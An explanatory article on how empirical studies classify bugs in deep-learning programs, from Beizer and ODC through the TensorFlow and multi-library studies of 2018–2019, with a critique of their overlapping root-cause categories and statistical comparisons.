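# How bugs in deep-learning systems are classified, and why the classifications need revision

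## What a deep-learning bug is and how researchers classify bugs

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The part that learns is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. A deep-learning system is software in which at least one part runs a trained network. The rest is usually ordinary code. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, describe an online transcription service in which a model turns uploaded speech into text, while a user interface, a payment system, a database and a monitoring component do everything else. The machine-learning (ML) component is the part whose behaviour comes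 from the model, together with its data and its training and inference code.

A bug is a defect that makes a system depart from its required behaviour. Programmers have classified bugs in ordinary software for decades, and since 2018 researchers have done the same for bugs in deep-learning systems. Most of the researchers' material comes from GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

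### From data to a running model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, divide a program written with TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning framework, into two phases. In the construction phase, the program defines a computation graph, a plan of the network's operations and the data that flow between them. In the execution phase, it runs that graph, first to train the network and then to test it. Training feeds in labelled examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps thousands of times. The developer doesn't write the final weights but does choose the hyperparameters, the settings of the training process, such as the learning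 rate, which controls the size of each shift.

A deep-learning program depends on many pieces of software and hardware. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the stack into five layers: the application, its libraries, the language runtime and graphics-card drivers, the operating system or container, and the hardware. Frameworks such as TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch belong to the library layer and supply ready-made operations. A compiler may come between the framework and the chip. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, captures the model's operations as a graph while the Python program runs, merges operations and plans memory use for speed, and generates code for the particular processor (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*). After training, serving software such as the inference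 engine vLLM loads the model and answers users' requests. The program also depends on data, because the model's weights are derived from them.

A bug in one layer often becomes visible in another. Huang and colleagues recorded where 446 bugs caused by missing or mismatched software and hardware arose and where they became visible, and the two places differed in 50.9% of cases. A case from August and September 2025 involved three layers at once. Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained of worse answers, but the mix of complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), records a separate root cause for each of several problems. According to InfoQ (2025), one was an error in routing requests to servers, another was a server misconfiguration that corrupted the output, and the last was a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips.

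### A loss function that fails after 8,000 steps

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their study with a bug from Stack Overflow question 33699174, *TensorFlow's ReluGrad claims input is not finite* (user1111929, 2015). The questioner took TensorFlow's tutorial program for recognising handwritten digits and gave it a different set of images. Training went well, reaching 91% accuracy, until the program crashed at about iteration 8,000.

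The trouble lay in the line that computed the loss. The tutorial used the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the network's output for class $i$, read as a probability, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. On paper every term with a zero label vanishes. But a computer stores numbers with limited precision, and as training pushed the outputs towards certainty, some $p_i$ shrank until the machine held it as exactly 0. The logarithm of 0 comes out as minus infinity, zero times minus infinity has no defined value, and the machine records NaN, "not a number". Any sum that contains a NaN is itself NaN, and the gradients computed from it ruin the weights. In a second question about the same bug, user1111929 printed the largest absolute weight of several layers at each step. At step 8602 the values were ordinary, 0.76 in the first layer. At step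 8603 every one of them read −3.4 × 10³⁸, which no absolute value can be.

TensorFlow reported the crash in one of the network's ordinary layers rather than at the loss line. Zhang and colleagues identify that layer as node h_fc3, while the original post identifies it as the first convolutional layer. To measure how misleading such reports are, Zhang and colleagues counted the execution steps between the reported location and the faulty one. The distance exceeded 8,000 for this bug. It was below 8 for all but one of the other bugs they measured, and the median was 0.

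The same code had run smoothly on the tutorial's own images. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the crash happen sooner. Training is also partly random, so one run might fail at iteration 7,900 and the next at 8,100. A developer who stops every test at 8,000 may or may not see the bug.

The recommended fix adds 10⁻⁹ to $p_i$ inside the logarithm. Other respondents preferred to set a small minimum for $p_i$, or to replace the handwritten line with TensorFlow's built-in cross-entropy function, which the questioner later recommended too.

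### Correct code, wrong system

A careful reader could find the 0 log 0 bug in the code, but some faults can't be found by reading the code line by line. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can misbehave even if the code that builds it has no bugs, because the developer set a training parameter badly or trained on unrepresentative data.

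Running a deep-learning system once does not show whether it has a bug. A traditional test compares an output with the correct answer, but a trained classifier gets some inputs wrong even when it has no bug. Developers therefore judge it by statistics such as accuracy or loss, which they compare with a threshold or track from one iteration to the next. One questioner in the data of Zhang and colleagues had a two-class model that never exceeded 69% accuracy, whatever optimiser, loss function or batch size they tried. About 69% of the data were zeros, which suggested that the model had learned to answer zero every time. The mistake was actually in the accuracy calculation, which used the network's raw scores where it needed probabilities. Some bugs took effect during training but the model still reached good accuracy, so only a code review revealed them.

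A silent bug gives wrong results without an error message. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, lists everyday examples: a layer that the program never calls, an optimiser created before the developer replaced the network's last layer, and a recurrent layer that treats the examples in a batch as successive time steps. The program still runs, and the loss even falls somewhat. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), no general test can catch all such bugs, because the correct result depends on the operation, the input and the context of the call.

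Silent bugs are common even in the infrastructure. Li and colleagues examined 296 PyTorch bug reports that developers had marked high priority within one year. In 57 of them, about 19%, torch.compile had produced a model that gave wrong outputs without warning. Nearly as many reports involved these silent errors as involved compiler crashes. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from converging in training.

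### Root cause, symptom, type, stage and fix

The root cause of a bug is the mistake or condition that produced it, and the symptom is what an observer sees when the bug takes effect. The same root cause can have an obvious symptom in one program and a silent one in another. A TensorFlow debugging guide works through the same mistake as in the Stack Overflow question, the logarithm of a zero output in a handwritten cross-entropy, in a newer version of the framework. There the program does not crash, but accuracy drops from 0.216 to 0.098 after the first step and stays at that level, which is chance for ten digits. One symptom can also have many causes. People who answered the second question had also run into NaN by dividing by the length of an empty text and by reading a table's column names as data.

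Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, therefore labelled each bug several times over, by type, root cause, effect and pipeline stage. The bug type is the kind of defect, for instance a data bug or a logic bug. Their pipeline has seven stages: data collection, data preparation, choice of model, training, evaluation, hyperparameter tuning and prediction. Other studies add the fix. For the running example the labels might look like this:

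| Aspect | The 0 log 0 bug |
|---|---|
| Root cause | Loss formula without a guard against a zero output |
| Symptom | Crash after about 8,000 iterations on some datasets |
| Bug type | Logic bug |
| Pipeline stage | Introduced when the developer wrote the loss, visible in training |
| Fix | Add 10⁻⁹ inside the logarithm |

These labels are less certain than they look in a table. "Logic bug" fits because Islam and colleagues include code without proper guarding conditions in that type. Zhang and colleagues discuss the bug under the root cause "Incorrect Model Parameter or Structure" because the fix inserts a new node into the computation graph. The bug would fit at least as well in Humbatova and colleagues' category for wrongly calculated loss functions, which is under training. Anyone comparing counts between studies has to account for this, since the same bug may be classified differently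 in each.

### How researchers build a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a classification whose categories form a hierarchy. Researchers begin by choosing a sample, and their choices limit what the taxonomy can contain. Zhang and colleagues excluded the words "install" and "build" from their Stack Overflow search, which kept out installation problems before anyone had read a post. Humbatova and colleagues applied a similar filter to question titles. On GitHub, they found that 97 of 100 randomly chosen items had nothing to do with using a deep-learning framework, so they kept only items that contained at least one of 105 relevant words, such as "layer" or "tensor".

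The next step is open coding, in which readers write a short label for what went wrong in each case, so that the categories come from the cases themselves. A reader of question 33699174 might write "wrong loss calculation". Humbatova and colleagues labelled 1,059 artefacts (posts, bug reports and code changes) this way, with at least two readers for each. To keep names consistent, they departed from strict open coding and had their software display the labels already in use. When two readers disagreed, a third read the case, and if that did not help, all the authors discussed it. They had to resolve conflicts over 111 artefacts, about one in ten. From the fourth round on, they grouped similar labels under broader headings, called inner categories.

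The remaining question is when to stop. The usual answer is saturation, the point at which further cases bring no new categories. The six rounds of Humbatova and colleagues went as follows:

| Round | Artefacts read | Relevant to deep learning | New inner categories | New leaf categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 110 | 16 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 134 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 126 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
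| 5 | 345 | 46 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 315 | 48 | 0 | 13 |

The researchers stopped after round six because no new inner category had appeared. The leaf categories, the lowest level, had not settled. 48 relevant artefacts still yielded 13 new ones, and interviews with developers later added another 27. Saturation in this sense shows that the upper levels were stable for one kind of source, but it is weak evidence that the list of bugs was complete.

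Later studies use variations of this procedure. In *EMBERS* (2026), a study of AI systems that research questions on the web, two people examined the same 100 failed runs and agreed on categories before dividing up the rest. *PROBE* (2026) uses the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the first step. The model reads a sample of bug titles and descriptions and devises the categories. Its instructions are to classify by root cause, never by symptom, and to ensure that every bug has exactly one obvious category. The 0 log 0 bug suggests that the last instruction is hard to satisfy.

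### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same bugs, some of their agreement is luck. Kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures how much readers agree beyond what chance would produce, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two readers, and Fleiss' kappa allows more. Suppose two readers sort 100 bugs into "crash" and "silent" and agree on 80. If each uses each label half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each labels 90% of the bugs "crash", chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

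Published kappa values are mostly high, but they depend on when the researchers measured them. Islam and colleagues measured a kappa close to 0 after labelling 5% of their posts. They held a training session, reached 0.82 at the next check, and stayed above 0.9 from then on. Morovati and colleagues had three people decide which code repositories were real machine-learning systems, and their kappa rose from about 0.33 to 0.90 when they relabelled the same 45 repositories after a discussion. Evidently the categories were not self-explanatory, and the later figures measure how well a small team has learned to apply its own conventions. Outsiders using the same written definitions might agree less often.

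Some aspects of a bug are also harder to agree on than others. Huang and colleagues reported kappa separately for eight aspects, and it was highest for symptoms, at 0.967, compared with 0.840 for root causes and 0.813 for fixes. This is expected, since bug reports usually include the symptom, while identifying the cause takes interpretation.

### Fixed classes and facets

An enumerative classification lists all its classes in advance, and the reader picks one. In a faceted classification, the reader describes a case by several traits. These traits can combine in new ways, and researchers can extend them as cases arrive. Humbatova and colleagues chose the faceted approach because they thought listing all classes in advance was too hard for a field that was still changing. Islam and colleagues took an intermediate approach, starting from a published taxonomy of ordinary software bugs and adding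 types where needed to fit their data.

Fixed classes let researchers compare bug counts across studies and years, but they lose detail. The class "logic bug", for example, covers both a wrong loop condition and a computation of 0 log 0, and it doesn't record that the 0 log 0 bug appears only on some datasets and after thousands of iterations.

Researchers also use the word "faceted" loosely. Humbatova and colleagues use it to mean that they built their categories from the bottom up, but they produced a single tree. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) is faceted in the fuller sense. It classifies bugs on four independent dimensions (bug type, root cause, symptom and location) and adds categories when a case fits none. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) uses separate taxonomies for fault types, symptoms and root causes, then searches statistically for combinations that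 tend to occur together. Separate facets also keep a bug's symptom distinct from its source. *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 silent errors in serving software for language models, reports that the most common symptom is worse scores on standard benchmarks (43.8%). In a separate count, it attributes 24.5% of the errors to kernels, the low-level routines that do the computing on the chip.

### What the categories are for

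Humbatova and colleagues name three uses for their taxonomy: developers can use it as a checklist, testers can design tests for each kind of fault, and researchers can seed artificial bugs that resemble real ones. The 0 log 0 bug already appears in one checklist, a collection of rules for checking code. Its entry, *Missing the mask of invalid value*, cites the Stack Overflow question and the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Humbatova and colleagues.

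Classifying bugs can help researchers design tests. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the silent compiler bugs in a benchmark by Li and colleagues, and none of those that arise while the compiler captures the graph. Li and colleagues then built a tool that alters existing tests to match the conditions under which each category of bug appears. It found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed.

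Researchers also seed bugs, which means inserting them into healthy models on purpose, but the detection rate for seeded bugs depends heavily on who chose the kinds. Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug, such as an optimiser that leaves out the last layer, to evaluate a tool that runs 18 quick checks before training. The tool detected 78% of the bugs inserted into 191 models from families new to the tool. However, of 28 real bugs that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, only 3 were of a kind that any such check of an untrained model could detect.

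Categories can also direct repair research. Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, matched published debugging methods against the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues and found that the methods covered 48% of its problems. They found no method for 52.6% of the problems that came from GitHub and 70.3% of those that developers had described in interviews.

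## From general defect schemes to the first lists for deep-learning programs, 1984 to 2019

The first researchers to classify bugs in deep-learning programs borrowed heavily from schemes for ordinary software. Islam and colleagues took their bug types from the 1984 taxonomy of Boris Beizer, who wrote handbooks on software testing. An earlier study of machine-learning libraries used categories that a NASA project had developed from an IBM scheme.

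### Three schemes for ordinary software

Beizer revised his taxonomy in 1990, and Otto Vinter later amended it. In the amended version, each bug has a number, and each further digit narrows the category. Class 3 holds structural bugs, which are bugs in the code itself. Within it, 32 is processing, 322 is the evaluation of expressions, 3222 is arithmetic, and 3222.1 is a wrong operator. A final 9 marks a bug that fits none of the finer categories. Other classes cover requirements, features, data and implementation. Implementation includes documentation, which is listed because it affects maintenance even when it doesn't affect how the software runs.

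Many bugs in deep-learning programs already fit categories in this scheme. The 0 log 0 bug would go under 325, for problems of precision and number representation. An array declared with the wrong dimensions is 412, and incompatibility with particular hardware, software or operating systems is 1248. A learning rate that is ten times too high would presumably be 4234, an incorrect constant. That label is accurate but nearly useless, because it also covers a wrong constant in a tax program, which gives a wrong amount at once. A wrong learning rate may spoil a model over thousands of steps, or do no harm on an easier dataset.

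Some of the categories also depend on what the programmer was thinking, so the same faulty line can be classified in two ways. Suppose the code reads the variable ABCD where it should read ABCE. If the programmer believed that ABCD was right, the bug is 4281, access to the wrong object. If the programmer meant to type ABCE, it is a typing mistake and belongs in class 5.

Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) at IBM wanted to use the stream of defects to tell whether a project was on course. They argued in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (ODC) that asking programmers where a defect had entered the project produced opinions rather than measurements. To avoid this guesswork, ODC has the programmer who corrects a defect choose its type according to the correction just made. The eight types are function (defects whose correction needs a formal design change), interface, checking, assignment,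 algorithm, timing, build/package/merge, and documentation.

The type is only one attribute of a defect in ODC. Developers also record its severity on a scale of 1 to 4, its impact on the customer, and its trigger, which helps to show how thorough inspections and tests have been. Chillarege and colleagues compare using these attributes to locating a point by its x, y and z coordinates. Causes and effects are recorded separately, so researchers can look for relations between them. In one pilot project, function defects grew to almost half of all defects by the last period, when few of them should have been left. This suggested that the design needed a fresh review rather than more testing.

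The scheme was designed to be independent of the product, but its list of defect types had to grow from five to eight when IBM moved from a proof of concept to production software. Large builds and concurrent processes there caused defects that the first list did not cover.

ODC's types are supposed to be mutually exclusive and together cover every case. Vijayaraghavan and Kaner (2003), in *Bug Taxonomies*, doubted that the categories in their own taxonomy of online-shop failures could ever be mutually exclusive, because a single bug often has several causes or symptoms. Some people had suggested adding an "others" category, which makes any list complete, but its usefulness was already in dispute.

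NASA's centres, by contrast, had too many schemes. In *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment* (2007), Shull, Feldman and colleagues collected records of 1,334 inspections with 6,110 defects from three sources, each with its own categories. They started from ODC, added categories for records that did not map onto it, and ended up with ten categories for design and code defects, including algorithm/method, assignment/initialization, logic and non-functional defects. Some of the translation was guesswork. For example, they moved "reliability" defects in requirements documents to "completeness" because they assumed that reliability problems usually come from something missing. In *Defect categorization* (2008), Seaman, Shull and colleagues described how they had reconciled the schemes.

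The ten categories for design and code omit ODC's build/package/merge type and cover documentation only as unclear comments, a kind of non-functional defect. This makes sense for inspections, in which people read code without building it, but it made the categories a poor starting point for classifying bugs in running systems.

### Counts from machine-learning libraries

Thung, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *An empirical study of bugs in machine learning systems*, applied the NASA categories to bugs in three open-source tools: Mahout for data mining, Lucene for text search and OpenNLP for language processing. They analysed 500 bugs, at most 200 from any project, according to Jia, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *The Symptoms, Causes, and Repairs of bugs inside a Deep Learning Library*. The largest category was algorithm/method (22.6%), followed by non-functional defects (15.6%) and assignment/initialization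 (13%).

These figures show little about bugs specific to machine learning. The NASA definition of algorithm/method covers any error in the steps that solve a problem, so a faulty search routine and a faulty training routine fall into the same category. The choice of tools also affects the figures, since Lucene is mainly a search library. Jia and colleagues later found that bugs inside TensorFlow resembled those in ordinary projects such as Mozilla more than those in Lucene.

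In 2017 Sun and colleagues sorted 329 reports from machine-learning libraries into seven categories. Like Thung and colleagues, they studied code that implements learning algorithms. Far more programmers only call that code, and they make different mistakes, such as feeding a network data of the wrong shape or choosing a learning rate that keeps it from learning.

### 175 bugs in TensorFlow programs

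Zhang and colleagues studied these users' bugs in 2018. They chose TensorFlow because 36,079 GitHub projects used it, 4.8 times as many as used PyTorch. They collected 175 bugs, 87 from Stack Overflow and 88 from eleven GitHub projects. Of the GitHub bugs, 40 came from a single project, tensorflow/models. They reproduced 151 of the bugs. Collecting and analysing all 175 took about 400 hours, or 2.3 hours per bug.

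They distinguish four symptoms. An error is a crash or an exception, including one caused by NaN. Low effectiveness means very poor accuracy or loss, or other unexpected output, and low efficiency means that the program runs slowly or never finishes. The symptom is unknown if nobody had described a consequence and the researchers could not produce one. Their counts of root causes and symptoms combine as follows:

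| Root cause | Stack Overflow | GitHub | Total | Error | Low effectiveness | Low efficiency | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API change | 8 | 36 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | 17 | 21 | 38 | 4 | 23 | 0 | 11 |
| API misuse | 27 | 6 | 33 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Unaligned tensor | 15 | 9 | 24 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion with the computation model | 14 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
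| Structure inefficiency | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 4 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 88 | 175 | 112 | 40 | 9 | 14 |

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. An API change bug occurs when a new version of TensorFlow no longer accepts code written for an older one. Developers usually fixed these bugs by renaming a function or reordering its arguments, a simple edit that is easy to get wrong when repeated across many files. In one project, a faulty script applied such a change inconsistently, and developers had to correct the same call three times.

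API misuse means that a developer called a function without understanding its assumptions. One questioner replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that keeps extra variables for the weights it adjusts. The program created its initialiser, the operation that gives variables their starting values, before it created Adam, so Adam's variables had no values and the program crashed. Moving one line fixed the bug. In a video-prediction project, a misplaced initialiser overwrote trained weights with random ones after the program had loaded them. The program did not crash, but a user reported blurred predictions and a poor loss.

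A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and an unaligned tensor is one whose shape differs from what the computation graph requires. Programmers make the same mistake with ordinary arrays, but in TensorFlow a tensor's shape could also remain partly unknown until the graph ran. One questioner tried to create a variable from such a tensor, which failed because TensorFlow needed the shape in advance.

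Confusion with the computation model comes from treating a TensorFlow program as if it ran line by line. One questioner tried to calculate Fibonacci numbers with three assignment operations and expected them to run in order, but TensorFlow could run them in any order. Another used Python's "if" to switch between two sets of parameters. Python evaluated the condition only once, while the program was building the graph, so the choice never changed. The questioner found the mistake by plotting two variables and seeing that they stayed constant. Of the 17 bugs in this category, 14 came from Stack Overflow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers usually notice the odd results and fix the problem before they commit their code.

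"Incorrect model parameter or structure" covers unsuitable settings, such as a poorly chosen learning rate, and faulty networks, such as one with a missing layer. These bugs usually show only after many rounds of training, mostly as low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues define "structure inefficiency" only by contrast with this category. It makes a program inefficient, whereas an incorrect parameter or structure makes it function incorrectly. "Others" covers generic bugs, such as undefined variables, and mistakes in preparing data.

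Zhang and colleagues put the 0 log 0 bug in the category for incorrect model parameters or structure, where crashes are unusual. They also put the model stuck at 69% accuracy there, although the mistake was in the code that calculated the accuracy and the network itself may have been fine. Both decisions are understandable because the layers, the loss and the accuracy were all nodes of one graph in the TensorFlow of the time, so correcting any of them looked like correcting the model's structure. But the resulting category mixes badly designed networks, numerically unsafe formulas and faulty measurements, which a developer would look for in different places.

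Zhang and colleagues inferred each bug's root cause from its fix, using code changes on GitHub and the answers that solved the problem on Stack Overflow. ODC works in much the same way. Labelling from fixes makes agreement easier, and the two labellers, working separately, disagreed on only five GitHub bugs and none from Stack Overflow. But this method also weakens one of the study's conclusions. In a small pilot analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that root causes correlate strongly with fix patterns, and they took this as encouragement for automatic repair. Some of that correlation must come from the method, because the labellers had used the fixes to determine the root causes.

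Zhang and colleagues also infer that problems specific to TensorFlow, rather than generic ones, are the main source of bugs in programs that use it, since only 12 of the 88 GitHub bugs fell under "others". But they had set out to collect bugs related to TensorFlow, so a less selective sample is needed to estimate how often these programs fail for ordinary reasons.

The data on symptoms are more reliable. Zhang and colleagues checked whether every input triggers each bug and whether the bug always causes a crash. Both were true of 82 bugs (46.9%), which any test run would reveal. Another 30 crashed only on some inputs or in some runs, and 63 did not reliably crash. All 44 bugs caused by API changes ended in an error, so they could account for up to 44 of the 82, or just over half. A sample taken in a period without major TensorFlow releases would therefore probably contain a larger share of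 bugs that are hard to detect.

### Five libraries and three separate labels

Islam and colleagues widened the search in 2019 to Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. They found 415 bugs in 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 555 in 500 GitHub commits, 100 from each library. They examined every changed line and could count several bugs in one commit, which is how they found 348 bugs in the 100 Keras commits, compared with 26 in the Caffe commits.

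In Islam and colleagues' classification, an API bug comes from the library's functions, for instance after a version change or because of confusing documentation. A coding bug is a syntax mistake. A data bug is input that is wrongly formatted or uncleaned before it reaches the model. Structural bugs are faults in the model, divided into control and sequence, data flow, initialization, logic and processing bugs. Processing bugs include the choice of an unsuitable algorithm. Non-model structural bugs occur outside the model and have the same subtypes except data flow, which would duplicate the data bug. A shape mismatch can therefore be a data bug, if it arises before the data enter the network, or a data flow bug, if it arises afterwards.

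For root causes, Islam and colleagues kept the seven categories of Zhang and colleagues and added three:

| Root cause | Definition in Islam and colleagues | Relation to Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| API change | A new library version is incompatible with existing code | Same |
| API misuse | The developer calls a function without fully understanding it or meeting its conditions | Same |
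| Confusion with the computation model | The developer misunderstands how the library computes, such as when it builds the graph and when it evaluates it | Same |
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | The model has a wrong structure or unsuitable parameters, and the program crashes | Mostly low accuracy there |
| Structure inefficiency | The same kind of modelling problem, but the result is bad performance | Slowness there |
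| Unaligned tensor | The input does not match the specification, usually while the program builds the graph | Same |
| Absence of inter-API compatibility | Two libraries do not work together | New |
| Absence of type checking | The developer passes an argument of the wrong type | New |
| Wrong documentation | The developer followed an incorrect description of a function | New |
| Others | Mistakes unrelated to deep learning, such as wrong syntax | Same |

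Islam and colleagues' example of missing compatibility is that developers could not use functions from NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, directly in Keras. Absence of type checking reflects Python itself, which does not check types before a program runs. It accounts for 30% of the Stack Overflow bugs for Theano, 15% for TensorFlow and 8% for Keras.

The other two added categories contain almost no bugs. Compatibility accounts for at most 1% of bugs for any library. Wrong documentation accounts for 6% of the Caffe bugs from Stack Overflow, about two of 35, and at most 1% for the other libraries. These numbers don't show that such causes are rare, because a post counted as a bug only if the accepted answer corrected how the questioner's code used the library.

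Islam and colleagues' example of an API change shows how similar that category is to a problem with installed versions. A Keras program stopped with an error because it passed the keyword "epochs" to the training function in an older version of the library. Keras 2 had introduced "epochs" as the new name for "nb_epoch", but Islam and colleagues mistakenly explain that Keras 2 had removed "epochs". The accepted fix was to write "nb_epoch", though installing Keras 2 would have solved the problem without any change to the code.

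There are six effects. A crash stops the program with an error message, and a hang leaves it running without a result. Memory out of bound means that the program runs out of memory. Bad performance is poor accuracy after training that seemed to go well. One questioner had this problem after passing a layer the vocabulary size instead of the vocabulary size plus one. Data corruption means that data change wrongly as they pass through the network, producing unexpected output. Incorrect functionality is unexpected behaviour without an error or warning. In the example, a program displayed a handwritten digit as a black square because it had converted pixel values between 0 and 1 to whole numbers, which turned nearly all of them into 0. This bug could equally be classified as data corruption.

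Crashes are the most common effect, averaging over 66% of the bugs on Stack Overflow. Bad performance ranges from 8% of the bugs for TensorFlow and Torch to 31% for Caffe, and incorrect functionality averages 12%. Data bugs are the most common type, at 26%, ahead of logic bugs in the model. Incorrect model parameters or structure caused 24% of the bugs on average. By pipeline stage, 32% of the bugs belong to data preparation, 27% to training and 23% to the choice of model.

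Labelling type, cause and effect separately follows ODC, but the labels are less independent than the scheme implies. An API change caused 68% of the API bugs and API misuse another 20%, so the type adds little information once the cause is known. API misuse also caused every initialization and processing bug outside the model, although these types are so rare on Stack Overflow that the figure is based on only a few cases. For logic bugs in the model, structure inefficiency caused 33% and incorrect parameters or structure 36%. The cause does add information about these bugs, if the two categories are really different causes.

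### A symptom in the list of causes

Both definitions separate the two categories by outcome. Zhang and colleagues classify a modelling mistake as structure inefficiency if the program is slow and as an incorrect parameter or structure if the results are wrong. Islam and colleagues separate the categories by whether the mistake leads to poor accuracy or a crash. Identifying the cause therefore requires first looking at the symptom, which the researchers have already recorded under its own heading.

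In one case from Islam and colleagues, a Keras model's validation accuracy stayed at about 57% from the first round of training to the tenth. Its loss hovered around 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a two-class model that gives each class a probability of one half. The model had therefore learned almost nothing. The recommended fix was to change the optimiser and set a learning rate of 0.01. Islam and colleagues classify the bug as structure inefficiency. Zhang and colleagues, however, use an unsuitable learning rate as their example of an incorrect model parameter, and the main symptom they expect from it is low accuracy.

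The categories also overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one of the three structure inefficiency bugs produced an error. API misuse caused four of the nine slow programs, while structure inefficiency caused only two.

The effect on the counts is visible where the two studies overlap, in TensorFlow bugs from Stack Overflow:

| Root cause | Zhang and colleagues (87 bugs) | Islam and colleagues (166 bugs) |
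|---|---|---|
| API change | 9% | 9% |
| Unaligned tensor | 17% | 16% |
| API misuse | 31% | 14% |
| Absence of type checking | no such category | 15% |
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | 20% | 26% |
| Structure inefficiency | 2% | 13% |
| Confusion with the computation model, and others | 21% | about 6% |
| Compatibility and wrong documentation | no such category | 1% |

The 6% is what remains after subtracting the other shares from 100. The reported share for structure inefficiency is six times as large in one study as in the other, but most of that gap probably comes from the changed definition. The studies agree closely on API changes and unaligned tensors, which developers can recognise from the error message or the fix. API misuse and type checking together account for 31% and 29%, and the three remaining causes from Zhang and colleagues' list plus "others" account for 43% and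 45%. These groupings were chosen with the numbers in view, so they prove little. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if both teams had read similar bugs and sorted them into categories differently.

A single category for wrong model structure or parameters, with crashes, poor accuracy and slowness as possible symptoms, would resolve most of these classification problems. It may be worth keeping a separate cause for networks that compute the right result wastefully, but its definition would have to describe the waste, such as repeated or unnecessary operations, so that a reader could identify it in the code without timing the program.

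### Stack Overflow and GitHub compared

Islam and colleagues also asked whether bugs follow the same pattern on Stack Overflow and GitHub. For each category, they used a t-test to compare the five libraries' percentages on one site with their percentages on the other. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups had the same true average. If the p-value was above 5%, they concluded that the patterns were similar. They report that, by this criterion, every root cause except API misuse is distributed similarly on the two sites.

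A high p-value does not support that conclusion. It means that the data are compatible with no difference, and with only five values on each side they are usually compatible with large differences too. API change is the clearest example:

| Share of bugs due to API change | Caffe | Keras | TensorFlow | Theano | Torch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 8% | 5.6% |
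| GitHub | 0% | 51% | 58% | 0% | 2% | 22.2% |

The averages differ by 16.6 percentage points, but the GitHub figures vary so much that the standard error of this difference is 13.3 points, which gives a p-value of 0.25. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the same numbers runs from about −14 to +47 points, so the result is not evidence of similarity.

The bugs themselves show a different pattern. For TensorFlow, about 15 of 166 bugs (9%) on Stack Overflow fall in this category, compared with 58 of 100 on GitHub. The gap would be roughly nine standard errors if the bugs were independent. They are not fully independent, because a single commit after an upgrade can contain many renamed calls, but Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in their own sample, with 9% on Stack Overflow and 41% on GitHub.

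The test can also miss differences that cancel out. Crashes are more frequent on GitHub than on Stack Overflow for Caffe, Keras and TensorFlow, but much less frequent for Theano (20% against 70%) and Torch (16% against 60%). The gap is at least 15 points for every library, but the averages are close, at 57% and 62%, and the p-value is 0.78.

The two sites may differ on API changes because an experienced developer who sees an error message rejecting a keyword knows what to look up, and fixes the code without posting a question. Misused functions puzzle developers more, and they make up 7% to 15% of the bugs on Stack Overflow but at most 4% on GitHub. Percentages from either site partly measure what people ask about or commit, and pooled percentages also depend on how many bugs each site contributed.

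### Categories that belonged to their time

Islam and colleagues looked for trends between 2015 and 2018. Data bugs fell from 30% to 10% in TensorFlow and from 27% to 15% in Keras. They attribute the decline to better data libraries such as pandas, but did not test this explanation. Logic bugs in Caffe models rose from 30% to 100%, but the study included only 35 Caffe bugs from Stack Overflow, so each yearly figure may be based on only a few posts.

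Changes in the software had a clearer influence. The GitHub histories in Zhang and colleagues' study span the release of TensorFlow 1.0, and some of the fixes are upgrades to that version. API change would probably not have been the largest category if TensorFlow had been changing less. Several of the libraries also became less prominent. The Theano team had announced in 2017 that major development would end, and PyTorch, which Islam and colleagues did not study, succeeded the older Torch.

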